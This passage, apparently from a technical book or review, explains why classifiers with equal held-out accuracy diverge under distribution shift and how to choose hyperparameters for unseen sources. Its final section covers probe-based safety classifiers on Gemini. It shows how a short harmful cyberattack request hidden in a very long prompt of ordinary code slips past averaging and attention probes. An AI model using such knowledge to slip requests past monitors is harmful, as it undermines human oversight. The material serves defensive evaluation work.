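Nobody can list every member of F* for a deep network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled some. They trained the same network many times, usually changing only the seed, and confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal. Then they ran a stress test on every copy and compared the spread of the stress-test scores with the spread of the held-out scores. They also checked whether the held-out score predicted the stress-test score, and whether the differences between copies were larger than chance errors would produce.

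For ImageNet they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million pictures, varying the seed and how they set the starting weights for fine-tuning. The stress tests were ImageNet-C at its highest severity and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

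| Test set | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 ResNets differ in accuracy by about half a percentage point on ordinary pictures and about 11 points on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict accuracy on corrupted ones, since the confidence interval for the correlation included zero for every type of corruption.

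How much the seed matters depends heavily on the shift. The largest ratio in the table is for pixelation, where the spread across seeds was about 22 times that on the standard test. On brightness and ObjectNet it was only a few times larger. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a summary for a wider audience, describes the variation on some tests as "orders of magnitude" larger than on the standard one, which is more than these ratios support.

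Models with equal accuracy can also disagree on many individual images. Two ResNets differing only in their random seed gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary test images and 51% of the ObjectNet images.

### Retinas, skin and kidney records

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning. When tested on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data, the copies varied more in AUC than they did on the standard test set.

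Some of the difference in spread could come from sample size, since the standard set had 3,712 pictures and the new camera's set only 287. If the copies made their mistakes independently, sampling noise alone would spread their scores about 3.6 times as widely on the smaller set. The researchers allowed for this in a statistical test and still found a larger spread on the new camera (one-sided p = 0.007). They also compared two copies and found that their calibration was nearly identical for each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different for the new one, so a clinic that set its threshold for one copy couldn't safely keep it for the other.

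The evidence from skin pictures is weaker. Ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions had similar overall accuracy, but their accuracy varied more within some skin types. To see whether small groups explained this, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels many times and measured the variation in the random groups. They call this analysis exploratory. Accuracy varied more than chance would easily explain in only one of the four skin types, which had 798 pictures (p = 0.03). With four tests, the chance of at least one result that low is about 11% even if the seed makes no difference.

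The health records came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The classifier predicts whether a patient will suffer acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Doctors diagnose the injury from blood creatinine, which hospitals usually measure as part of a morning routine. A sample taken at another hour often means that someone is already worried about the patient. Its timing therefore helps predict the injury, as test orders did in the earlier examples, but timetables differ between hospitals.

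The researchers trained 15 copies, using five seeds for each of three kinds of recurrent network. On the ordinary test set, a version of average precision adjusted for how common the injury is ranged only from 34.6 to 36.6. They then moved each patient's whole record to a different time of day, and in a second test also removed the blood tests not needed for the diagnosis. Scores fell and spread out, most of all in the second test. Two copies that differed only in their seed reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that changed were for different patients or different moments in each copy. (Kidney function does vary somewhat over the day, so the first change isn't purely a change of timetable.)

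### A shared drop and a wide spread

A similar drop in every copy, unlike a spread between copies, suggests that the training data conflicts with the intended use. For example, the doctors who drew ink marks around suspicious skin lesions may have known things that the picture doesn't show, so a classifier that ignored the ink would score worse on the training distribution. Training rewards the wrong behaviour, so another seed won't help. The team must get different data or stop the classifier from using the ink.

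If the copies vary widely, some members of F* handle the shift with no loss of held-out accuracy, and training merely failed to select them. The team can then add a requirement to the training procedure, or choose among the copies, without expecting held-out accuracy to fall.

A shared drop has other possible causes, though, such as information lost to severe pixelation. In the kidney study, D'Amour and colleagues also trained a version without the time of day, and it scored just as well on ordinary data. All the copies trained with the time of day used it to some extent, although it was unnecessary for that score. When every seed relies on the same unnecessary input, the resulting drop can be mistaken for a conflict in the data.

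Most of the results in the ImageNet table show both patterns, but the drop shared by all copies is much larger than the differences between them. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of 56 points, while the standard deviation between copies was 2.4. The best of 50 copies would probably still score only about 25%. Choosing a lucky seed can make the difference when a decision is close, but it won't make up for a drop that large.

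### Testing the copy that will be released

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that stress-test results are "statements about individual model checkpoints", meaning particular sets of trained weights. A team therefore has to test the classifier it will release. If it retrains after the test, even with the same code and data, it has a new classifier and must test again. Teams that retrain every night need to run the stress tests automatically as part of every retraining.

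Many text classifiers start from a language model that another organisation has pretrained, and the seed used in that pretraining may also affect the results. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of one such model, BERT, and fine-tuned each 20 times to decide which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test measured how far the answers followed gender stereotypes about occupations, and their correlation with the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An earlier comparison of different types of model had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model. The results clustered by pretrained copy, so a team that downloads one pretrained model and varies only the fine-tuning seed will see just part of the possible variation.

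Measuring the spread also takes many copies. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.8 to 1.2 times the estimate with 50 copies, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. With three, the number of seeds in the scanner experiments, it runs from about half to more than six times the estimate. Three copies may reveal a large problem, but they can't show that a procedure is stable. Varying only the seed also underestimates the total uncertainty, because other arbitrary choices in training, including hyperparameters, can change the result.

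A team that trains several copies may release the one with the best stress-test score. Part of that copy's lead will be luck with the test cases, so the team should score it again on fresh ones. The team should also expect the best copy on one test to be ordinary on another. Among the 100 language classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, success on one stress test did little to predict success on most of the others. Averaging the predictions of all the copies is a common way to raise accuracy on unshifted data, but the average includes copies that handle the shift badly, so it may do worse than a single carefully chosen copy.

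### When the better model stays better

All this might suggest that the held-out score is useless for predicting performance after a shift, but across models of very different quality it often predicts it extremely well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on the original distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one. In many cases the points lay close to a line after a probit transform, which replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area below it:

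Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before) + b

With a = 0.7 and b = 0, a model with 90% accuracy falls to about 82% and one with 95% falls to about 88%. The line explained 99.7% of the variation for 1,060 models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version, and 98.4% for 162 models of satellite images tested on later years. Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of training data generally moved a model along the line rather than off it.

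*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) attributes the linear trend to a similarity between models. For any two of 66 ImageNet networks, less than 9% of images, and usually less than 5%, were classified correctly by the weaker network but incorrectly by the stronger one. The stronger network therefore correctly classifies nearly every image the weaker one does, as well as others. If a shift changes the proportions of easy, medium and hard images only moderately, the accuracies must stay close to a line.

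A large change in the data can break the pattern even when each model correctly classifies everything the weaker ones do. In one example, three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. All three handle an easy group that makes up 60% of the data, the second and third also handle a medium group of 10%, and only the third handles a harder group of another 10%. If the easy group shrinks to 50%, the medium group grows to 40% and the harder group disappears, the accuracies become 50%, 90% and 90%, so the third model loses its advantage over the second.

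These results are compatible with the seed experiments. A line fitted to models of widely different accuracy can explain nearly all the variation and still miss individual models by a few percentage points. Models that differ only in their seed have almost the same accuracy before the shift, so the line predicts almost the same accuracy for them afterwards, and the differences that appear between them are scatter around the line.

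When candidate models differ clearly in held-out accuracy and the expected shift resembles one that shows the pattern, the line supports choosing the most accurate one. Miller and colleagues attach the same condition about the shift, because some of the shifts they tested showed no such line. On CIFAR-10 with independent Gaussian noise in every pixel, the line explained only 44% of the variation. When they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images have, the line explained 93%.

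The worst exception was in medicine, where Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals and tested them on slides from another. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Accuracy still varied widely when they averaged each type of model over ten training runs, so seeds alone don't explain the variation. Held-out accuracy at the training hospitals would therefore have been almost useless for choosing among these models for the new hospital.

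*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the relation can even reverse. Noisy training data and many irrelevant features can together be enough to make the models that were more accurate before a shift do worse than the others after it.

### Subsets on which the better models do worse

A reversal can also hide inside a shifted data set that shows the usual rising line. Suppose model B beats model A on the original data, and a hospital tests both on new patients. (The numbers are invented.)

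| New patients | Share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 77% | 75% | 73% |
| Second group | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| All | 100% | 69% | 75% |

B is slightly worse for more than three-quarters of the patients, but it looks better overall because its large gain in the smaller group outweighs that loss.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched for such groups with a method called OODSelect. They trained hundreds or thousands of models on each original data set and recorded which shifted examples each model classified correctly. They then used an optimiser to give each shifted example a weight between 0 and 1, to find a subset of a chosen size on which the models' accuracy correlated as negatively as possible with their accuracy on the original data. They computed the final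 correlation on models the optimiser hadn't used.

The table gives the largest subsets they report with a correlation below −0.3.

| Task and shift | Shifted examples | Subset | Share | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| Toxic comments, other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Tumour slides, new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
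| Wildlife photographs, new location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| Objects, from photographs and paintings to sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the images and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. It stayed positive on random subsets. On the images that most models got wrong, it was near zero, so OODSelect was not just selecting hard images. The negative correlation was weaker but still present when the researchers used some families of networks to select the subset and others to test it.

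In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations don't establish a claim that strong. At a correlation of −0.60, accuracy on the original data accounts for about 36% of the variation in accuracy between models on the subset. The best model will tend to be below average there, but it needn't be the worst, and the correlation doesn't measure how many percentage points it trails by.

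The subsets were also found by searching for exactly this pattern. Tests on models left out of the search show that the chosen images are difficult for better models in general, but they don't show how to recognise a new patient who belongs with them. The share of patients labelled with "other" pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, was only slightly higher in the chest X-ray subset than in the whole set (68% against 61%). For the tumour slides, the researchers had little information that could explain the choice. Salaudeen and colleagues say in their abstract that the positive overall correlation "can be" an artifact of mixing different kinds of examples, and the evidence supports that wording.

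A hospital choosing between two classifiers can't train 1,800 models, but it can run both on a few hundred labelled cases from the new setting and compare them case by case. Suppose that, on 500 X-rays, the new classifier is right on 60 that the old one gets wrong, and wrong on 35 that the old one gets right. The new classifier is five percentage points more accurate overall, but a radiologist should still look through the 35. If many of them show a pacemaker, the hospital should collect fresh X-rays of patients with pacemakers and score both classifiers on those before it switches. It needs fresh X-rays because a classifier will always look bad on a group picked out from its mistakes if it is scored on the same cases.

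## Choosing hyperparameters for images from an unseen source

A team can use a few hundred labelled X-rays from a new hospital to compare two finished classifiers, but it often has to choose hyperparameters without any labelled cases from that hospital. For example, it may have images from three hospitals and need settings that will work at a fourth. Researchers call each source of data a domain, and the unseen one the target.

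The team may use a poor setting, or it may choose the setting that scores best on its validation data and find that another one is better after the shift. The scores below are invented.

| Configuration | Validation accuracy | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 80% |
| B | 91.5% | 84% |
| C | 85% | 70% |

C is a poor configuration, and the shift doubles its shortfall, from 7 points below the best validation score to 14 points below the best shifted score. Most teams would choose A, but under the shift it scores 4 points lower than B, which reaches 84%. They could hardly have predicted this gap from the validation data. With 1,000 validation cases, the 95% interval around 92% is about 1.7 points either way, so A and B are practically tied.

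### Running the test

The team can measure both losses with the same training runs. It varies the settings around its chosen configuration and retrains the classifier each time. For one or two hyperparameters it can use a grid, for example a third of the chosen learning rate, the chosen rate and three times that rate. With six hyperparameters, even three values each would take 729 runs, so the team tries random combinations instead. It should draw learning rates on a logarithmic scale, because about 90% of uniform draws between 0.00001 and 0.003 would be above 0.0003, leaving the low rates almost untested.

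The team then scores every model on validation data and on shifted data, and reports all the scores. It compares each score with the best score on the same data to measure the loss from a poor setting. It then measures the loss from choosing a model by validation score, by subtracting the shifted-data score of the model that did best on validation data from the best shifted-data score. If small changes to the chosen hyperparameters sharply reduce accuracy, the team shouldn't keep retraining on new data with the old settings.

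### What equal tuning did to specialised methods

Researchers have designed many training methods for unseen sources, often to make a classifier rely on features that work in every training source. The usual baseline, called empirical risk minimisation, trains on all the sources together.

A comparison with this baseline is misleading if one method gets more tuning. Suppose a method's score varies between settings with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 20 random settings will then score about 3.7 points higher, on average, than a single random one. A researcher who tries 20 settings for a new method and one for the baseline could report this gain even if the new method is no better.

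*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, software for comparing domain generalization methods under the same procedure. Its first release included nine algorithms, seven data sets and three ways of choosing hyperparameters: validation on images pooled from all the training sources, validation on one of those sources held out of training, and validation on the target itself. The last is called oracle selection because a team without target labels couldn't use it.

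Careful tuning of the baseline removed most of the specialised methods' apparent advantage. In describing this result, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) say in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* that ordinary training outperformed the specialised methods. Kutlusan and Li (2026) say more cautiously in *Medical Image Segmentation* that ordinary training was competitive with most of them.

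Jeon and colleagues ran their own larger comparison of 26 algorithms and more than 100,000 models, tuning on validation data from the training distribution. On three real-world image collections, a pretrained ResNet-18 averaged 61.6% accuracy. Adding standard augmentation, which trains on randomly altered pictures, raised this to between 66.5% and 70.3%, depending on the recipe. The specialised methods ranged from 57.9% to 69.7%, so some of them helped too. But when the networks started from random weights, all four augmentation recipes did worse on these collections than the plain ResNet-18.

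The result of a comparison can also depend on a single setting, even when both methods are given reasonable ones. Kutlusan and Li compared retraining all of a vision model's weights with LoRA, which freezes the weights and trains small added matrices. A hyperparameter called the rank determines the size of those matrices. At rank 8, a common default, full retraining was significantly better on two of three sets of skin images. At rank 32, LoRA was significantly better on one of those two sets, and the difference on the other was no longer significant. Both comparisons used three seeds, so a reader who saw only the first would have had little reason to doubt it.

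### Validation on held-out sources

A team with images from three hospitals could imitate deployment at an unseen hospital when it chooses hyperparameters. It would train on two hospitals, validate on the third, and repeat this until each hospital has been left out once. Pooled validation instead uses held-out images from all three hospitals, so every validation image comes from a hospital the model was trained on. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) tests whether leaving out whole sources leads to better choices.

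A preliminary experiment used two datasets. PACS contains about 10,000 paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of seven kinds of object, and the other dataset contains 8,000 reviews of four kinds of product. Each style or product category served in turn as the target. Zaveri compared two search methods, each limited to 100 configurations. Random search draws configurations independently. Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of ten configurations through the range of settings, pulling each towards the best ones that it and its neighbours have reached.

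Each search maximised either accuracy in pooled validation or a held-out-source score, the average of the mean and lowest accuracies across the held-out sources. (All accuracies in the study are balanced, meaning they average the share of correct answers in each class.) With particle swarm optimisation, settings chosen by the held-out-source score were 0.12 points less accurate than those chosen by pooled validation on the PACS targets (95% interval for the difference −1.03 to +0.83) and 0.34 points less accurate on the reviews (−0.65 to −0.05). Poor searching doesn't explain this well, because the swarm reached higher held-out-source scores than random search did.

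For the main study, Zaveri replaced the searches with a fixed pool of 64 configurations, spread evenly over six hyperparameters: the learning rate of the final layer, the relative learning rate of the block before it, weight decay (a form of regularisation), dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network in training), label smoothing (training towards less certain answers) and a momentum setting. The classifier was a pretrained ResNet-18 with its earlier layers frozen, and each training run lasted 200 updates.

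Zaveri used two image collections, VLCS and Office-Home, to develop a selection rule, and looked at the target scores of all 64 configurations while doing so. The rule has three steps:

1. Rank the configurations by pooled validation and keep the best 16.
2. For each of these, compute its mean accuracy over the held-out sources and subtract the standard deviation between sources.
3. Choose the configuration with the highest result.

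Suppose one configuration scores 80%, 70% and 60% on three held-out sources, and another scores 68%, 67% and 66% (invented numbers). The mean minus the standard deviation is 61.8% for the first and 66.2% for the second, so the rule selects the second, although its mean is lower (67% against 70%).

Zaveri then tested the rule, without changing it further, on two new collections. TerraIncognita contains photographs from wildlife cameras at four locations, and SVIRO contains computer-generated pictures of the back seats of ten car models. Each location or car model served once as the target, and Zaveri averaged each selected configuration over five training runs.

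| Collection | Targets | Accuracy with pooled validation | Change with the frozen rule | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | 4 | 24.1% | +0.444 points | 2 | 2 |
| SVIRO | 10 | 94.5% | −0.251 points | 3 | 7 |
| Both, weighted equally | 14 | – | +0.097 points | 5 | 9 |

The 95% interval for the combined change runs from −0.685 to +0.960 points, so the study found no reliable gain but can't rule out a gain or loss of more than half a point. The sign of the change depends on the weighting, since counting all 14 targets equally would give about −0.05 points. The rule gained 2.7 points at one camera location and lost 4.3 points in one car. On TerraIncognita, both methods chose classifiers that were right only about a quarter of the time, so switching methods would hardly have made the classifier usable.

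For all 14 targets, the frozen rule chose a configuration with a better held-out-source score than the pooled choice, but only five of those configurations also beat it on the target. Zaveri suggests several explanations without claiming to have tested them. The training sources may differ from one another in ways that have little to do with how the target differs from them. Each validation model also trains on one source fewer than the final model, which can change the best settings. Finally, a score that penalises variation between sources is sensitive to noise in each source's accuracy.

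Holding out sources therefore won't necessarily lead a team to better settings, but it may still show how far accuracy could fall on an unseen source. Pooled validation greatly understates that drop. On PACS, the winning configurations averaged 94.4% in pooled validation and 73.5% on the targets.

### Learning rates for polyp images

Kutlusan and Li provide related evidence from segmentation, where a model outlines a lesion instead of classifying the whole image. They measured quality with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect outline scores 1.

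Six searches over learning rates or LoRA ranks all selected settings using validation images from the training sources. In five of them, another setting did better on at least one test set. The table shows a search over learning rates for a model that finds polyps in colonoscopy images. The training data included no images from either test collection.

| Learning rate | Validation | CVC-ColonDB | ETIS |
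|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.887 | 0.726 | 0.651 |
| 0.003 | 0.871 | 0.729 | 0.569 |
| 0.001 (chosen) | 0.896 | 0.720 | 0.687 |
| 0.0003 | 0.883 | 0.689 | 0.660 |

On CVC-ColonDB, the chosen learning rate scored 0.009 below the best one. This difference is too small to interpret, because when Kutlusan and Li repeated one run with the same seed, its score changed by up to 0.013, as some of the random choices in their training did not depend on the seed. On ETIS, a learning rate of 0.003 would have lowered the score by 0.118, although its validation score was only 0.025 lower. In this search, a poor setting could lower the score far more than the validation choice did.

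The count of five searches out of six is less serious than it sounds, because noise alone could produce it. If four settings were equally good and noise affected each of three test sets independently, the chosen setting would score highest on all three in only one search out of 64. Kutlusan and Li conclude only that the best validation setting isn't the best one for every new source. They don't claim that choosing it measurably hurts performance.

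### Preserved rankings and preserved scores

Even if A, B and C in the invented example had each lost 20 points, A would still be the right choice. For this reason, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* that validation remains useful for selection as long as it approximately preserves the order of the candidates, however far their scores fall.

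The researchers tested this on biological tasks in which a network predicts a number. For each task, they trained 48 configurations and computed the Spearman correlation between validation loss and loss after the shift. This correlation is 1 when both losses rank the configurations in the same order and −1 when the orders are reversed. It ranged from 0.44 to 0.77 for properties of molecules, even when they had deliberately built a mismatch between training and test data. It was 0.19 for responses to unseen drugs, and 0.01 and −0.10 for two protein tasks.

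In the protein task with the correlation of −0.10, every variant in the test data was fitter than the fittest in the training data. The configuration that did best on the test data had about twice the learning rate and four times the width of the one chosen on validation data, and less regularisation. Choosing on validation data led to a mean squared error of 22.9, compared with 20.6 for the best candidate. In the other protein task, even perfect selection would rarely have helped. After the researchers excluded degenerate networks, there were 18 repetitions out of 20 in which no candidate beat a constant prediction of the training average.

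Nagarsekar and colleagues hoped to replace or supplement validation with measurements of the trained network, such as the curvature of the loss around its weights. None reliably improved the choice of hyperparameters where validation rankings had become unreliable. One even favoured networks that gave almost the same answer for every input.

A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee a good choice either. If a shift reversed the order of the ten best of 64 configurations and left the others in place, the correlation would still be 0.99, but the validation winner would drop to tenth. Zaveri found a similar mismatch on the two collections used to develop the selection rule. The last column gives the average gap on the target between the chosen configuration and the best of the 64.

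| Score used to choose | Rank correlation, VLCS | Rank correlation, Office-Home | Average loss from the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 points |
| Mean over held-out sources | 0.67 | 0.98 | 2.06 points |
| The same mean minus the standard deviation | 0.52 | 0.97 | 1.16 points |

The mean over held-out sources ranked the whole pool of configurations better than the mean minus the standard deviation did, but its top choices were worse. Pooled validation had the smallest loss relative to the best configuration, at 0.94 points. The gap between the best and the median configuration ranged from 2.8 to 9.5 points across the targets, so pooled validation avoided most of the loss that an arbitrary choice could cause. Its true loss is probably a little under 0.94 points, because the best of 64 noisy scores is partly due to chance.

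### Which hyperparameters mattered

The hyperparameters that matter most under shift can have little effect on the ordinary test score. Kutlusan and Li trained a U-Net, a common segmentation network, on 326 polyp images and changed its settings one at a time:

| Change | Dice, familiar sources | Dice, new sources |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.795 | 0.585 |
| A quarter of the parameters | 0.779 | 0.565 |
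| Dropout | 0.782 | 0.578 |
| Heavier weight decay | 0.795 | 0.602 |
| Stronger augmentation | 0.803 | 0.641 |

Stronger augmentation added 0.057 on the new sources but only 0.008 on the familiar ones. Heavier weight decay added 0.017 on the new sources and nothing on the familiar ones, so a team that looked only at the familiar sources would have no reason to use it. Each result comes from a single run, though, and the gain from weight decay is barely larger than the variation between repeated runs. Less regularisation worked better on the protein task, so heavier weight decay isn't a safe general rule.

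A hyperparameter can also affect validation scores but have almost no effect under shift. For breast ultrasound, raising the LoRA rank from 4 to 32 added 0.046 to the validation score but changed the scores on two new sources by less than 0.005.

Hyperparameters also affect one another. When Kutlusan and Li trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), rank 16 beat rank 4 by 0.030 on one of the new ultrasound collections. After 40 epochs the difference was only 0.001, so rank 4 had mostly needed more training. A team that varies only the rank could mistake slow training for a lack of capacity, which is a good reason to vary several hyperparameters together.

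In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) found less sensitivity to hyperparameters. They chose fine-tuning settings by accuracy on the original distribution, and report that other reasonable settings gave similar robustness. They define robustness as how far a model's accuracy on shifted data lies above the line fitted to models trained from scratch. A poor learning rate can therefore lower accuracy on both the original and shifted data without changing this measure of robustness.

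In their experiments, starting from a pretrained network mattered more, but only for some shifts. It helped when the new pictures were unlike anything in the training data, for example upside down. It hardly helped when class frequencies changed, or when a tint no longer appeared with the classes it had accompanied in training.

How well the validation score predicts robustness also depends on how the images change. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares ways of fine-tuning image networks. In its results, performance on unaltered images correlated most strongly with robustness to common perturbations and least strongly with robustness to attacks that limit the total change to an image's pixels. A team that expects attackers therefore has less reason to rely on a ranking by validation score.

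### The cost of repeated training

Validation on held-out sources requires more training runs because each configuration must be trained once for every source left out. In the confirmation stage of Zaveri's study, with three seeds per configuration, pooled validation took 2,688 runs over the 14 targets. Validation on held-out sources took another 4,896, even though only 16 of the 64 configurations reached that step. This nearly tripled the total number of runs without a reliable gain.

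Researchers often reduce computation by trying fewer configurations. *PGrad* (2023), which proposes a training method for unseen sources, follows DomainBed's procedure with two random configurations per search and three repetitions. A collection with n sources then needs 6n runs per method, or 24 for PACS. Two random draws have a 36% chance of including at least one of the best fifth of all configurations, compared with 99% for 20 draws. *PGrad* draws from a fairly narrow range, which partly compensates for the small number of draws if the range contains good settings for the new data.

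Shorter training runs also save money, but the ultrasound results show that how the settings rank can change with the length of training. A team can use short runs to discard clearly poor settings, then run the rest for the full training time.

Because results vary between seeds, comparing configurations takes more runs. For the configurations that Zaveri evaluated, the median standard deviation between seeds was 2.3 points on TerraIncognita and 1.2 on SVIRO. In 11 of the 14 comparisons, the frozen rule's choice beat the pooled choice with some seeds and lost with others. If runs varied independently with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, a team would need more than 150 seeds for each of two configurations to measure their difference to within half a point. A team would do better to treat such configurations as tied and choose the one that is cheaper to run.

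### Tuning on the stress test

If a team scores 64 configurations under a shift, the one with the best score may be a good choice for release, but part of its lead will be luck, as with the best of several seeds. Suppose all 64 models are truly 80% accurate and make their mistakes independently. On a test of 1,000 cases, the best of them will score about 83%. Real models share many of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller.

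The team also loses its evidence about unseen sources if it chooses the settings using images from hospital D. Those images have then influenced the classifier, even though it wasn't trained on them. This is a subtler form of the problem that arises when a team adds darkened pictures to the training data and then reports the score on a darkening test.

*Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports choosing hyperparameters by accuracy on the target data because DomainBed's search required too much computation. It compares its method with baselines that also used target data. The comparison can therefore be fair, but the accuracies are weak evidence of how well the methods would work at a hospital that has no labelled cases to tune on.

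According to *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), DomainBed's developers recommended that researchers disclose oracle selection and state how they limit access to the target. The paper also shows why researchers are tempted to use the target, since versions of a model with high validation accuracy often did poorly on it. The paper attributes this to validation data containing the same misleading correlations as the training data, so a model that relies on them scores well in validation.

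A selection rule can also overfit to a stress test. After the confirmation results were in, Zaveri noticed that the frozen rule had five wins and three losses when its choice ranked between second and eighth in pooled validation, and no wins and six losses when it ranked lower. Zaveri then limited the rule to the top eight configurations, but across all four collections this version averaged 0.37 points worse than pooled validation, because shortening the list also changes which configurations the rule chooses. Zaveri also picked the rule that looked best on three collections and scored it on the fourth, which lost an average of 0.43 points over the four possible splits.

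A team can divide its shifted datasets between tuning and testing before it starts. If it has labelled images from five outside hospitals, it might use three to compare settings and keep two for a single final test. The team should write down any rule for breaking ties in advance and include it in the final test. If the classifier fails and the team tunes it again, those two hospitals have become part of the tuning data, and the next final test will need images from other hospitals.

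## Safety classifiers when the language model or its traffic changes

A safety classifier flags harmful or disallowed inputs or outputs of a language model. Some take the text itself as input. Others take numbers that the language model computes while it processes the text. A new version of the model produces different numbers for the same text, much as a new scanner changes the images that an X-ray classifier receives.

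A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model then computes a list of numbers, or vector, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained on these vectors, usually from a single layer. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x + b

If the score reaches a threshold, the probe flags the text. A probe adds very little computation because the language model has already produced x.

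A team can foresee at least three changes. The language model will get updates, people will paste in longer documents or hold longer conversations, and harmless users will bring topics and formats that the training data lacked. An update doesn't change how a text classifier scores a given text, but the updated model may write different answers for the classifier to check. Changes in traffic affect both kinds of classifier.

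### From short prompts to very long ones

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that read a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash language model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained nearly all of the probes without very long inputs. The short harmful requests had fewer than 10,000 tokens. For the long test sets, the team combined whole code repositories with either harmful requests or harmless coding questions. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

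A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens can miss a short harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each token of a harmful request scores 4 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. A 100-token request averages 4 on its own, but if it is in a 900,000-token prompt that is otherwise ordinary code, the average is almost exactly −1.

An attention probe computes a weighted average and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. If each token of the request gets 1,000 times the weight of a token of code, the request makes up 91% of the total weight in a 10,000-token prompt, and the score is about 3.5. In a 900,000-token prompt, the request's share falls to 10% and the score to −0.5.

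Kramár and colleagues tried two probe designs that prevent ordinary text from diluting a harmful passage. Their MultiMax probe has several sets of learned weights, called heads, and each head keeps only its highest-scoring token. The other design computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. With either design, a longer prompt contains more harmless tokens or windows that could score highly by accident. They also searched through about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score.

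The table gives error rates in per cent. The last row shows Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to judge each request.

| Classifier | Short harmful requests missed | Long harmful requests missed | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
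| MultiMax probe | 15.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7.8 |
| Attention in windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| AlphaEvolve design | 9.7 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The ordinary attention probe misses a tenth of the short harmful requests and almost nine-tenths of the long ones. Its false alarms on long prompts fall to zero, so a team that tracked only complaints from harmless users might think the probe had improved. MultiMax instead flags too many long harmless prompts, and one version with 20 heads flagged 82% of them.

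Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the vectors for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit into the processors' memory. The windowed design did nearly as well when trained on short prompts, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments.

Their summary score shows little of this. It is a weighted average of the error rates, and when they chose thresholds they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed requests. The attention probe misses 88% of long harmful requests and the windowed probe misses 3%, but their overall errors by this score are 3.5% and 2.6%. A team should set a separate error limit for each group of inputs it cares about.

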